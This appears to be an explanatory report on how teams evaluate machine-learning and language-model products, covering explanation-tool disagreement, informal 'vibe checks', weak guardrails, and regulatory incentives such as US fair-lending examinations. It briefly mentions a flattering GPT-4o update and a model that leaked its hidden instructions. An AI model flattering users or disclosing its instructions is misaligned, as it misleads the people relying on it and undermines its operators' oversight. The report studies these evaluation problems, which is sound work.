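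Experts were more sceptical, partly because they could not tell how SHAP produced its numbers. Their scepticism made them harder to mislead but did not always help them find faults. Some charts showed signs that the model had overfitted, meaning it had learned from a few unusual passengers instead of a general pattern. Several experts blamed SHAP for this and used it less. Only two recognised that the fault was in the data or the model and that SHAP had helped to reveal it.

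### When two tools disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees belonged to explainability groups and mailing lists at three companies, so they probably used such tools more than most data scientists do.

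Nearly all the interviewees thought comparing the raw scores was pointless, because each tool calculates them differently. They looked instead at which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one pushed the prediction up or down. One interviewee had seen a loan refusal where one tool showed a past bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against. The interviewee was willing to trust the prediction with the first explanation but not with the second, even though the model and its decision were the same.

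Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of inputs that appear in both tools' top *k*:

feature agreement = (number of inputs in both top-*k* lists) / *k*

If two top-five lists have three inputs in common, their agreement is 3/5, or 0.6. Rank agreement counts only inputs that hold the same position in both lists. Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words that six tools gave for a model that sorted news articles by topic. In most pairs of tools, fewer than a tenth of the words had the same rank. For a model that recognised objects in images, LIME and SHAP agreed on about 95% of the top regions, but some tools that scored individual pixels hardly agreed.

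Two explanation tools can give different results for the same prediction and both be correct, because they may measure different things. For example, suppose a credit model rewards monthly income up to $5,000 and ignores anything above that. The average applicant earns $3,000, and one applicant earns $8,000. SHAP may rank income first for this applicant because it compares the applicant with the average. A gradient-based tool, which measures the effect of a tiny change in each input, will give income a score of zero because a tiny change at $8,000 has no effect. A data scientist should use SHAP to learn why this applicant did better than others, and the gradient-based tool to learn whether a small error in the recorded income would change the result.

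Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of explanations for a model that predicted whether a defendant was at high risk of reoffending. When the explanations disagreed, people chose SHAP in about two-thirds of the cases where it was an option. In 33% of cases, they said one method was better in general, for example because it was newer or had a stronger theory behind it. In 32%, they said one explanation fitted their intuition, and in 23%, they said LIME or SHAP suited tabular data.

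Fourteen participants said they encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven picked a tool by their own criteria, such as ease of use, and five did not know how to resolve the disagreements. Only two suggested measuring how faithfully each explanation reflected the model.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation tools agree more often. This may reduce confusion among practitioners, but agreement wouldn't show that a model is sound. For example, two tools could both correctly show that the census model predicts high incomes for 38-year-olds.

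### Does a plausible explanation end the search?

People in these studies repeatedly judged an explanation by whether it matched their expectations. If it did, they took that as evidence that the model worked and stopped looking. The same thing happened in the churn project at DeltaTribe, where a list of familiar inputs convinced analysts that the model worked. An explanation tool can therefore lead people to check less than they would have without it.

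To see how this could do harm, suppose that 20 out of 100 models have a serious fault. A reviewer finds the explanations for six of these odd, investigates, and catches all six faults. The explanations for the other 14 look plausible. The team could also inspect the data directly, which would catch half of any faults.

| What the team does | Faulty models released |
|---|---|
| Inspects the data and uses no explanation tool | 10 |
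| Reviews explanations and inspects the data only if they look odd | 14 |
| Reviews explanations and always inspects the data | 7 |

The tool is useful in the last case and harmful in the second, although it works equally well in both. Even if all 80 sound models have plausible explanations, 14 of the 94 models that pass the review are faulty. The review therefore lowers the share of faulty models only from 20% to 15%, which doesn't justify skipping the other check.

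Explanations do sometimes expose a real fault. One company that Bhatt and colleagues studied analysed drivers' facial expressions on video, using one model to detect smiles and another to detect raised cheeks. Its engineers used heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output, and saw that the cheek detector was relying on the mouth. People usually raise their cheeks when they smile, so the model had learned to treat a smile as a sign of raised cheeks. An ordinary test set would contain the same pattern, so the detector could have scored well on it.

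This case fits the mechanism because the engineers knew where cheeks are, so they had a definite expectation that the heatmap contradicted. The smile detector also focused on the mouth, which the engineers found acceptable. If that model had relied on something irrelevant near the mouth, such as a moustache, a glance at the heatmap might have reassured them. The company also had trouble using the method widely, because engineers could review the heatmaps for one video but not for 100 million frames.

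The mechanism is harder to apply to the altered ages in the census data, because people reacted differently to the same spike. Four of the 11 participants in the first study were suspicious of it, and a survey respondent asked, "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?" A surprising chart therefore leads some people to investigate and others to invent a reason for it. Naqvi and colleagues also saw experts blame the tool. Explanations seem most likely to expose a fault when readers know the subject well enough to be surprised and trust the tool enough to take the surprise seriously.

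Some of these faults could have been found without an explanation tool. One of Naqvi and colleagues' experts said that instead of looking at SHAP values, "I would just plot the age distribution." With the altered census data, that plot would have shown far too many 38-year-olds among the high earners. The cheek detector is a better argument for explanation tools, because nothing was wrong with the individual videos. Engineers could have caught that fault by testing on people who raise their cheeks without smiling, but they would first have had to suspect that the detector was relying on the mouth.

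None of these studies directly shows that explanation tools reduce checking. Kaur and colleagues gave every participant a tool, so their study can't show how many of the planted faults the same people would have found without one. They cite an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, which found that people who saw more of a model's workings could be worse at noticing its mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This suggests that explanations may also hide faults by overloading people who are still looking for them. To separate overload from reduced checking, researchers could give data scientists the same faulty model, randomly assign half of them an explanation tool, and record which other checks each person runs and which faults they find.

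## How teams check products built on language models

The data scientists in those studies could inspect both the model and its training data. Teams that build on another company's language model see only what they send to it and what comes back. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 products that use language models to carry out tasks in several steps. Seventeen ran on closed models, and 14 used a model without training it further.

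### What changes when the model belongs to someone else

A team that builds a product on a language model works mainly through the prompt, the text sent to the model with each request. The prompt contains the user's question and the team's instructions, such as "answer politely". In many products, a program also searches a set of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. Practitioners call this retrieval. A wrong answer may therefore come from the instructions, the retrieved passages or the model, and the team can read only the first two.

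Answers also vary between runs, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) quotes a practitioner describing outputs that worked "two times in five". A tester who tries such a feature once has a 40% chance of seeing it work and may then conclude that it is fine.

Many tasks have no single right answer to test against. In *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, a study of product teams at Microsoft, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) quote one participant whose team had "gotten into so many arguments" over what counts as a bug. Another participant often had to explain to engineers that 63 failures on a benchmark could be acceptable. The engineers were used to software tests, which all have to pass.

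Finally, the supplier may release a new model. One team in the study by Pan and colleagues kept an old model running alongside the new one because the team's prompts and tests were tailored to the old model's behavior.

### Ten evaluation activities

Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people between February and May 2025 who worked on products such as clinical transcription, in-car voice assistants and legal search. Their organisations ranged in size from fewer than five staff to more than 500. Most interviewees built on existing models and had no dedicated evaluation staff or tools. The researchers sorted what the interviewees described into ten activities.

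| Activity | What it involves | Participants (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Vibe checks | Trying the product informally and judging by feel | 12 |
| User feedback | Ratings, interviews, watching people use it | 17 |
| Expert evaluation | Lawyers, designers or other specialists review answers repeatedly | 15 |
| Automated tests | Metrics, leaderboards, or a second model as judge | 13 |
| Extracting criteria | Turning "useful" or "engaging" into something testable | 14 |
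| Choosing metrics | Picking numbers the team can act on or explain | 14 |
| Systematising | Turning one-off tests into reusable ones | 11 |
| Alignment | Meetings to agree on what to evaluate | 13 |
| Documentation | Recording metrics, prompts and test data | 6 |
| Advocacy | Persuading colleagues to fund and prioritise evaluation | 10 |

Participants wanted automated tests they could run at scale, but none had found any that were reliable enough. One called public benchmarks "bordering on useless" for his product. Simple user ratings were a poor substitute. A practitioner in legal research pointed out that an answer about the law can go wrong in several specific ways, and a thumbs-down doesn't show which.

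Some teams chose a metric because it was easy to communicate. A data scientist who worked on content moderation reported the F<sub>1</sub> score to have "one number", even though her audience didn't necessarily know what it meant. It combines precision and recall:

F<sub>1</sub> = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A filter with 90% precision and 50% recall has an F1 score of 0.64, and so does one with 50% precision and 90% recall. The first misses half of the harmful posts and the second misses a tenth, so a team that cares about safety needs to see both precision and recall.

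The participants also described five challenges. Ten struggled to agree on what an evaluation was for. Thirteen found it hard to define what to measure and what would count as a good result, and 13 didn't know which method to use. Ten faced practical barriers such as unstable software or a shortage of experts. Seventeen could not turn their results into improvements, which van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap.

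Definitions were hard to write, partly because they depended on the product. One participant screened content for a music catalogue, where lyrics contain every swear word and one artist is called Child Abuse, so an ordinary list of blocked words was useless. Another participant's colleagues rejected several proposed measures before settling on groundedness, the degree to which retrieved documents support an answer, because it was the one "they were rejecting the least".

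### What people do in a vibe check

One engineer called vibe checks "irreplaceable", but only three of the 12 people who used them could explain their method with any clarity. One deliberately showed colleagues a flawed prototype so that they would see its errors and think about safeguards. Another turned what he liked and disliked in the answers into written criteria.

The third, a designer of a creative-writing assistant, kept what she called a "gigantic spreadsheet". She ran the same kind of prompt for different fictional characters and checked whether each answer would sound like a real person if she said it aloud, and whether it sounded like the character she could hear in her head. She gave each answer a mark, she thought out of ten, and looked at which prompt did best overall, though she said the process was still based on vibes.

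Her spreadsheet solved one problem with vibe checks by letting her compare each version with the previous week's instead of relying on memory. The marks were still one person's judgement, and another reader might have heard the characters differently.

Developers and users can disagree about what counts as a bug. A team working on a voice assistant for cars watched people think aloud while trying it. When the assistant did something only roughly related to a request, the technical staff saw a bug, but users were delighted that it had done what they wanted.

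Practitioners judged generated text by hand well before ChatGPT. For *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (2022), Zhou, Daumé and colleagues interviewed 18 people and surveyed 61, most of them researchers. In the survey, 77% said they always or often examined generated text themselves, but only 38% of those usually followed a formal method. More respondents considered this inspection reliable (71%) than automatic metrics (50%). Even so, 85% regularly used automatic metrics, and 54% thought it good practice to use as many as possible.

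*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) defines "vibe-testing" as adapting both what you ask a model and how you judge its answer. A person might use a task from their own work, for example, and care more about clarity than brevity. Itzhak and colleagues surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all with technical backgrounds, and analysed 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, forums, news sites and YouTube. In the survey, 82% had vibe-tested a model and 86% had met one that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

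The researchers then automated both choices. A language model rewrote programming problems to suit an imagined user, such as a student with little experience who wanted clear explanations. Two models answered each problem, and other language models judged which answer that user would prefer. If only one answer passed the problem's tests, it won automatically. With the original problems, the judges chose GPT-5.1 over a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, for the beginner 3% of the time. Personalising the problems raised this to 77%, while neutral rewording raised it only to 6%.

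This is decent evidence that the best model depends on who is asking and how. The size of the effect is less certain, because GPT-5.1 was also one of the judges and the researchers' small check against human opinion was inconclusive for the personalised problems. The study left out stability and safety, two qualities that people look for in vibe tests, so it can't show whether vibe-testing works as a safety check.

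### From a bad result to a repair

A vibe check or a test can show that something is wrong without showing what to change. One team that van der Maden and colleagues describe tried its chatbot on a range of people, and a young Black woman said it seemed "really patronizing". The developers hadn't noticed this but accepted that they had to fix it. They could rewrite the instructions about tone, change the chatbot's persona, shorten its answers or restructure the conversation, but her comment gave them no reason to choose one over another.

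A factual error can be just as hard to trace. Suppose an employee asks her company's chatbot how much parental leave she can take. A search program looks for relevant passages, the product puts them into the prompt with its instructions, and the model writes an answer. The chatbot says 12 weeks, but the company recently raised the limit to 16. At least four faults could produce that answer.

| What went wrong | Do the retrieved passages support the answer? | Likely repair |
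|---|---|---|
| The search found last year's policy | Yes | Remove old documents |
| The search found nothing useful, so the model guessed | No | Improve the search |
| The search found the new policy, but the model misread it | No | Change the model or the prompt |
| The search found both policies, and the instructions didn't say which to prefer | Yes | Rewrite the instructions |

The employee clicks thumbs-down in all four cases. A groundedness score would separate the guess and the misreading from the other two faults, but an answer based on last year's policy would still score well. An average score of 0.5 over thousands of questions could come from many different mixtures of these faults.

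To find the cause, the team could paste the new policy into the prompt by hand. If the chatbot then answers correctly, the problem is probably in the search. But answers vary from run to run, so one correct answer is weak evidence. If a repair raises the success rate from 40% to 60%, the team needs nearly 100 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

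Parts of the product can also interact. A data scientist told van der Maden and colleagues that a problem may come from "the combination of these six things", and that finding it takes a separate set of tests. If each of six parts has three possible settings, there are 3<sup>6</sup> = 729 combinations. The researchers recommend changing one part at a time, which means testing only 12 alternatives to the current version but can miss a fault that disappears only when two parts change together. Some teams give up on diagnosis, and one participant said it was sometimes "just easier to redo the whole thing".

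Difficulty with diagnosis doesn't explain every failure to act. The participant whose colleagues had settled on groundedness asked them what they would do if the score was 0.5. The best answer was that they would "monitor for trends", and nobody replied when she asked whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores. A team needs to know a fault's cause to repair it, but not to hold back a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Her team lacked a threshold and someone willing to enforce it, so the results-actionability gap seems to cover both a technical problem and an organisational one.

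### Who decides what a good answer is

A team that can repair its product still needs someone to decide what the product should do. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* describes how one team approached this decision over 12 weeks in the summer of 2025. Three developers at an American university and consultants from its teaching centre were building a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching.

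The developers wrote the first criteria themselves, using advice they found online, but judged them too generic. Their project manager guessed that their own criteria would rate six out of ten and that experts could raise this to nine. The team then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts. The experts revised the criteria and compared the chatbot's answers with scores from an LLM judge, a second language model that applies written criteria.

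The experts found answers that they and the judge rated differently. They tried to clarify the wording of the criteria, but they couldn't see new scores immediately after a change, so most of their edits were small. Some also lost track of the task. One said it took her a minute to work out that the judge was evaluating the chatbot while the experts were evaluating the criteria.

The team next asked experts to score whole conversations, but this proved too tedious, so the developers took over. They reasoned that the workshops had taught them how an expert would apply the criteria. They also adjusted the judge's prompt until its rankings came closer to the human ones, although its scores could still change when someone added to the prompt. The developers therefore judged whether their own chatbot met a definition of good performance that experts had shaped. The study doesn't report how often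 the developers' scores matched those an expert would have given.

The team also cited a shortage of time to justify other decisions. Eighteen experts had produced more than 130 practice conversations with a simulated instructor, too few to train the model, so the team generated 1,000 artificial ones in the same style. It trained the model on these without evaluating them directly, and checked only the trained model's answers.

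The developers also treated a criterion as less important if most answers got a perfect score on it. This makes sense for choosing between two models, since a criterion that both pass can't separate them, but it is a bad rule for safety. One of the experts stressed that instructors sometimes come to the centre in a vulnerable position and need confidentiality. A chatbot should get a perfect score on confidentiality every time, and the team needs to keep testing this to notice if an update lowers the score.

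*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* covers one small team, and a company might have more money for experts. But these experts said that they were willing to take part because they trusted the university, and that they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial project.

### Do more resources solve the problem?

Microsoft's developers describe many of the same difficulties, even though the company has far more staff and infrastructure than most of these teams. Nahar and colleagues interviewed 26 people there and received 332 survey responses, 182 of them about products built on language models. Fewer than 3% of the people they emailed replied, so the percentages may not represent the company.

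In the survey, 76.6% of respondents reported manual effort in evaluation. Van der Maden and colleagues incorrectly cite this figure as the share of effort that teams spend on manual testing. They also write that only 36.3% have proper evaluation mechanisms, but 36.3% of respondents actually reported that teams lack such mechanisms or use them inconsistently.

About half of the respondents (50.6%) had used LLM judges, and nearly all who had found them at least somewhat useful. But 65.6% reported that evaluations by language models were unreliable and often needed several attempts. Nahar and colleagues also saw teams use a judge for tasks where an exact test would have been better, such as checking whether generated code follows the rules of its programming language.

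Microsoft has safety procedures that a small company may lack. Every team interviewed used staged releases, and a feature built on a language model needs approval from an internal Deployment Safety Board before release and again after its model changes. Even so, only 55.9% of respondents reported safety evaluation, 48% red-teaming and 39.7% tests for bias and fairness. Some respondents may have left these checks to specialist colleagues, so the figures may understate how many products were checked.

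Extra layers of protection can also create false confidence. One participant described three guardrails against inappropriate answers: the model's own training, an instruction to be polite and avoid medical or legal advice, and a filter on inputs and outputs. Nahar and colleagues regard only the filter as a real guardrail. The other two rely on the model behaving as intended, which is what a guardrail is supposed to guarantee.

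Privacy rules make these products harder to check, and more money can't solve the problem. Developers at Microsoft aren't allowed to read customers' conversations, so some teams have a language model score the conversations and report only the result. These teams are using one opaque model to monitor another, and they can't check the scores against the conversations.

### Necessary adaptation or stopgap?

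Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal judgement is a necessary adaptation to language models. A general-purpose model may do well on a public benchmark but badly in a particular product. People legitimately disagree about what a good answer is, and familiar metrics often don't match users' experience. People judging by feel can notice qualities that nobody has defined yet, as happened with OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update. The researchers also note that practitioners relied on manual evaluation in the 2022 and 2024 studies as well as in their own.

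That last argument is weaker than it looks, since a stopgap can persist for years if nobody has time to replace it. Van der Maden and colleagues list four causes, one of which is that new evaluation tools take too long to learn, and better tools could change that. Their participants also mostly didn't consider their own methods adequate. Eleven were trying to make them more systematic, and one called his team's approach "not at all scientific". The researchers acknowledge that their background in human-computer interaction, which has a tradition of qualitative methods, influences how they see this.

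Pan and colleagues found that, among 31 survey respondents with a product in use or on trial, 74% relied on people to check outputs and 52% used an LLM judge. Fifteen of the 20 teams they studied in depth had no benchmark set, meaning a fixed collection of tasks with expected answers. Pan and colleagues think human review may last as a deliberate part of the design. Some of that review is quite formal. In two of the products, an LLM judge gives each answer a confidence score, and experts check the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the rest.

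Teams may well always need human judgement, but it doesn't have to be informal. No formula can replace the designer's ear for dialogue, but she could ask a colleague to mark the same answers without knowing which prompt produced them. Informal checks are most useful at the start, when a team doesn't know what to look for. Once someone has noticed a fault, the team can write a test for it, and relying on memory and feel after that is only a temporary substitute for the test.

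### Which safety failures informal checks miss

A vibe check tends to catch failures that are frequent and easy to see, such as a rude tone, an absurd answer or a refusal to answer harmless questions. It usually misses rare failures, as does a small first stage of a release. A tester who tries 30 prompts has about a 3% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 uses.

Testers also tend to ask what a cooperative user would ask. Participants interviewed by Van der Maden and colleagues described testing only the "happy path", where everything goes as planned, as one of their difficulties, since it leaves out attacks and unusual requests. An engineer at Microsoft said the company's teams had been caught off guard several times, and gave the example of a model that "blurbs out" its entire hidden instructions. Informal testing includes attacks only if someone thinks to try them, though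 some teams do invite experts to do so. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed put quality and correctness ahead of security. They relied mainly on limiting what the product could do, such as letting it read data but not change anything.

Some errors look correct to the person checking. A practitioner who worked on clinical transcription warned that one wrong word can negate a whole report. For example, if a fluent report left out "no" before "sign of infection", it would pass a vibe check by anyone who hadn't heard the consultation.

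Testers can easily miss harm to a group they don't belong to, as the developers of the patronising chatbot found. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) is based on interviews with 12 practitioners who evaluated language-model products for representational harms, such as stereotyping or demeaning a group. They wanted to use publicly available datasets and metrics for measuring these harms but often could not. According to an earlier account of the interviews, *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), half of the 12 worked at large technology companies, so a lack of resources probably isn't the whole explanation. Zhou and colleagues had found in 2022 that only 30% of their respondents systematically measured toxic language, and 20% measured other problems of fairness and inclusion.

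Testers can't detect some other failures by reading the model's output on the day it is written. One company in the study by Pan and colleagues used a language model for insurance work, and its team learned about mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

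## Who asks for a safety check: roles, incentives and regulators

Some of the teams described so far knew about a risk but didn't check for it. For example, OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, and BBC staff wanted to compare audiences by age but had no tool to do it. A rival explanation is that teams run the checks that people with power over them ask for, and their beliefs about opacity matter much less.

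If practitioners' beliefs determine which safety checks they run, teams that worry about their models should check more than teams that don't. If incentives determine this, teams should run checks that a client or regulator demands even when they think the checks are pointless, and worried teams should often skip checks that nobody demands or pays for.

### Builders, breakers and consumers

Hong and colleagues sorted the people around a model into three roles. Builders design, train and test the model and connect it to the company's data. Breakers, such as domain experts, product managers and auditors, know the subject, the product or the law well enough to find faults, though they may know little about machine learning. Consumers, such as doctors and loan officers, use the model's output, and many of them work for the company that built it. One person can have more than one role.

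| Stage | Who asks | What they want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model exists | Builders and domain experts | Which inputs make sense, given what drives the outcome? |
| Before the model exists | Auditors | What does each input mean, and could using it break the law? |
| Building and testing | Builders | Does the model handle test cases as expected, and is it better than the last version? |
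| Building and testing | Domain experts | Has it learned a meaningless pattern, or could it make a catastrophic mistake? |
| In use | Builders | Is a fault in the model or in the software around it? |
| In use | Consumers | Why did it predict this, and what can I change? |

People ask these questions because of their jobs, and only some of the questions concern safety. Bank representatives had a strong interest in granting more loans, so they wanted explanations that helped them turn a refusal into an approval. An auditor may not be able to tell from such an explanation whether the refusal was lawful.

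Builders had their own reason to explain models: they needed the trust of colleagues who could block a model. In the following cases, checks happened because someone had the authority to refuse the model. A data engineer at a bank described having to convince the model risk officer that a model was needed and would not be biased. Builders in heavily regulated industries sometimes worked with auditors at the start to write a "model white paper" justifying every input.

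But trust could also reduce checking. A data scientist in finance spent years giving plots and other information to internal audit, legal and compliance staff. Once they trusted him, his team faced fewer restrictions on the types of model it could use and had to do less monitoring. That is reasonable if the team has earned the trust, but it also rewards builders for choosing reassuring explanations. In the experiments by Kaur and colleagues, even data scientists often accepted false charts.

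Nineteen of the 22 interviewees were data scientists or engineers, so most of this evidence about breakers and consumers comes from builders.

### Choosing a model that others will accept

Public bodies have also changed their models to satisfy the people who would use them. Veale (2017) interviewed 27 people in five countries for *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications*, mostly public servants and contractors working on machine-learning projects. Two tax agencies had staff who could build neural networks to detect fraudulent returns, but they often chose logistic regression or random forests because they had to explain the system to colleagues. Bell and colleagues used a random forest as the opaque model in their experiment, so the agencies seem to have cared more about whether their colleagues would accept a method than whether people could fully follow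 it.

A contractor built a model for the police that scored gang members' risk of involvement in knife crime. The police wanted to understand how the model worked, so the contractor cut the input variables from 18,000 to 200, then 20, then 8. Before building anything, it had agreed with the police on a target accuracy of about 75%, which removed the pressure to add complexity for a few more percentage points. The police's wish to understand the model also led the contractor to train it with and without sensitive variables and show them the accuracy of each version. The police then decided which version was appropriate.

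Other incentives favoured opacity. One tax agency feared that its model would become less useful if the public knew the weight of each input. Another hid individual risk indicators from its own auditors because it worried they would investigate those indicators instead of following the model's output. This also kept auditors from noticing when the model had flagged a business for a bad reason. Veale found that most fears of gaming were precautionary rather than based on experience. The prison services of the UK and the Netherlands publish the weights in their models of reoffending, so secrecy isn't always necessary.

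Senior staff may not understand a model's fault even when the modeller does. A modeller at a regional police department was trying to predict where human trafficking would occur. The few recorded cases came from car washes, which officers had investigated after a tip-off, so the model learned where the car washes were. The modeller knew this but said that this kind of feedback loop was hard to explain to senior staff.

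### Concern without money or an owner

Worrying about harm doesn't seem to be enough to make companies check for it. This is clearest at companies with little money, where many staff are worried but can't afford to look. Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, interviewed 17 people, mostly at start-ups and small companies. Nearly every organisation was seriously concerned about releasing a biased model, but no interviewee described an effective way to evaluate fairness.

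Cost was often the obstacle. Training the same model several times on the same data can produce versions with different faults, so large companies often train several and release the best. Only one company in the study did this. A start-up that analysed videos of dogs could not afford to, and its model sometimes got worse without warning after retraining. It therefore avoided adding new kinds of data until users needed them. This kept the product stable during testing, but in a released product it could leave a bias in place for longer.

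Beliefs still influenced what people thought was worth checking. An executive at a medical diagnostics start-up considered explanations unnecessary because the product only supported a human's decision. The executive also called its blind spots "low risk", since a mistake would mean a $300 procedure instead of one costing $50 to $60. Hopkins and Booth point out that patients might not consider that low risk, and that people tend to defer to a model even when they would do better alone.

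Four interviewees thought they could understand an opaque model well enough by trying inputs and examining the outputs. This is also one of the least demanding checks available, so it is hard to know whether their belief led them to run it or whether they came to believe in it because they lacked the resources to do more.

A law did not always help either. Researchers disagree about whether GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. None of the interviewees was directly concerned about having to provide one. But the best-resourced company had spent more than six months of engineering time changing how it handled data. Customers asked it to delete their data, but nobody seems to have asked for explanations.

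The BBC's written principles called for transparency and explainability, but staff did not agree on who was in charge of them. For *Navigating the responsible AI landscape*, Cools (2025) interviewed 22 BBC staff between September and December 2023. Some named the editorial policy staff, others the Responsible AI group or the lawyers. One said that "everyone's responsibility leads to nobody's responsibility", and another had "no idea who's responsible".

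A BBC staff member who worked on responsible AI said that some colleagues first thought about explainability when they reached the prototype stage. By then a team has usually chosen its inputs and type of model, so changes take more work. The BBC did have some controls. Projects needed approval from several departments, and technical teams had to log their decisions.

In January 2024 the BBC introduced a governance framework with committees to review particular uses of AI. Cools suggests it as a model for other organisations. The interviews ended before the framework began, so they show why staff wanted such a framework but not whether this one worked.

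### Lenders that have to check

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits US lenders from discriminating, and regulators visit lenders to check whether they comply. Regulators long applied the act to both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a policy that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group, when the lender has no business need for it or could reasonably meet that need in a less harmful way.

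Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how lenders test their models. All the interviewees who worked at lenders covered by the law described a dedicated fair-lending team. The lenders also had required procedures, which typically included these steps:

1. Risk rating: staff decide how much testing a model needs. Models that approve loans or set prices get the most because they affect customers directly.
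2. Variable review: staff ask whether each input has a sensible connection to creditworthiness, and test whether it is a proxy for race or another protected characteristic. Some lenders keep a red list of banned inputs, a yellow list of inputs that need more analysis and a green list of acceptable ones.
3. Disparity test: for high-risk models, the fair-lending team compares results for different groups.
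4. Search for an alternative: if the disparity is too large, staff look for a model that performs about as well with a smaller one.

This is far more than the small companies did. A lawyer at one lender said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review", and a specialist who works with lenders said that nobody does it out of kindness.

The most important pressure came from routine examinations. Financial regulators can inspect a lender whether or not they suspect discrimination, and can order it to fix weaknesses in its procedures. The US agency that enforces the law against employment discrimination, by contrast, relies almost entirely on complaints. A rejected borrower rarely knows how a model treated other applicants, so complaints are likely to miss a lot of discrimination. The same lawyer said the lender searched for fairer models and documented the search more to avoid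 an unpleasant examination than out of fear of lawsuits.

Examiners' expectations also limited what lenders tested for. The law protects several characteristics, but according to one engineer, lenders mostly tested for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that. Another lawyer said that testing without a legal mandate could increase a company's legal risk, which would give the company a reason not to test. Presumably the risk is that a disparity the company finds but doesn't fix could be used against it.

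### The same duty, very different tests

Black and colleagues found that lenders differed widely in how they tested, partly because regulators had given them few concrete instructions. Some used the adverse impact ratio:

adverse impact ratio = approval rate for the protected group / approval rate for the comparison group

Suppose a model approves 70% of white applicants and 49% of Black applicants. A lender that compares approval rates would probably investigate, because the ratio is 0.49/0.70 = 0.7. One lender in the study instead compared the model's predictions with past default rates. If 5% of white borrowers and 9% of Black borrowers had defaulted, and the model predicted the same rates, this lender would consider the model low risk. This comparison shows that the model hasn't worsened the historical difference, but not whether Black borrowers had defaulted more often because earlier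 lenders gave them worse terms.

Lenders varied just as much in how they searched for a fairer model. Most interviewees described "drop-one" analysis, in which staff remove one input, retrain the model, put the input back and remove the next. This can fail when two inputs carry the same information. If an applicant's postcode and nearest branch both reveal race, a model that loses one can still use the other. A few lenders trained thousands of candidate models with different designs and chose the fairest of those whose performance was within 1–2% of the best.

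Many lenders accepted almost no loss of performance. One specialist described modellers who kept a model that scored 0.5 on a measure of how well it separated defaulters from other borrowers, and rejected a fairer one that scored 0.49. The specialist pointed out that lenders let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, and asked why the same loss was unacceptable when it would reduce a disparity. A lender that accepts a loss to save work can't also claim that the loss is too large to accept for fairness, unless it can show some other difference between the two cases.

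Beliefs about the law also limited the search. Many lenders thought that using data on race while developing a model could itself count as disparate treatment, even if the aim was to reduce discrimination, a reading that Black and colleagues dispute. Lenders who read the law this way often withheld such data from the people who built the models, and some withheld the test results too. One engineer described a company that had created a new form of opacity between its own teams by telling modellers to change a model without letting them see the analysis that showed what was wrong.

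Another lender gave its modellers an automatic tool that estimated bias without revealing anyone's race. The lender limited how often they could run the tool, because someone who tried 150 versions might work out the hidden information.

Most interviewees believed that complex models needed newer methods than drop-one analysis, but many lenders kept using it, partly because regulators had not clearly approved the alternatives. This supports the incentive explanation, since people kept running a check they considered inadequate. The business side also made the final decision, and could reject a fairer model and accept the legal risk.

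A required check could become a formality. One interviewee who had been both a regulator and an engineer said that many institutions wanted a "credible performance" of searching for a fairer model. Lenders prepared memos for regulators listing a model's inputs, its test results and the reasons for keeping it despite a disparity. Such a memo could record a serious search or justify a decision the lender had already made.

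### What happens when examiners stop asking

Government policy has since changed. In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop examining for disparate impact, according to the OCC's *Fair Lending* (2025). Examiners should also stop requesting a bank's own analysis of its disparate-impact risk, according to Orrick's *OCC removes reference to disparate impact for examiners* (2025). That October the OCC deferred all fair-lending examinations until the end of January 2026, according to an internal email reported in Bloomberg Law's *OCC Pauses Fair Lending Exams Even as It Probes 'Debanking'* (2025).

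The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), another regulator of lenders, told Congress in spring 2026 that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). It also issued a rule, in force since 21 July 2026, stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact claims.

Lenders still have some reasons to test. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* notes that intentional discrimination remains illegal, including when a lender deliberately uses a proxy, and that state laws and the Fair Housing Act may still create liability for disparate impact. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders not to abandon disparate-impact analysis altogether. The rule is also being challenged in court. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts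 association of community developers sued on 29 October 2026, according to Rouzer's (2026) *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from one of the organisations representing them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second suit against the rule.

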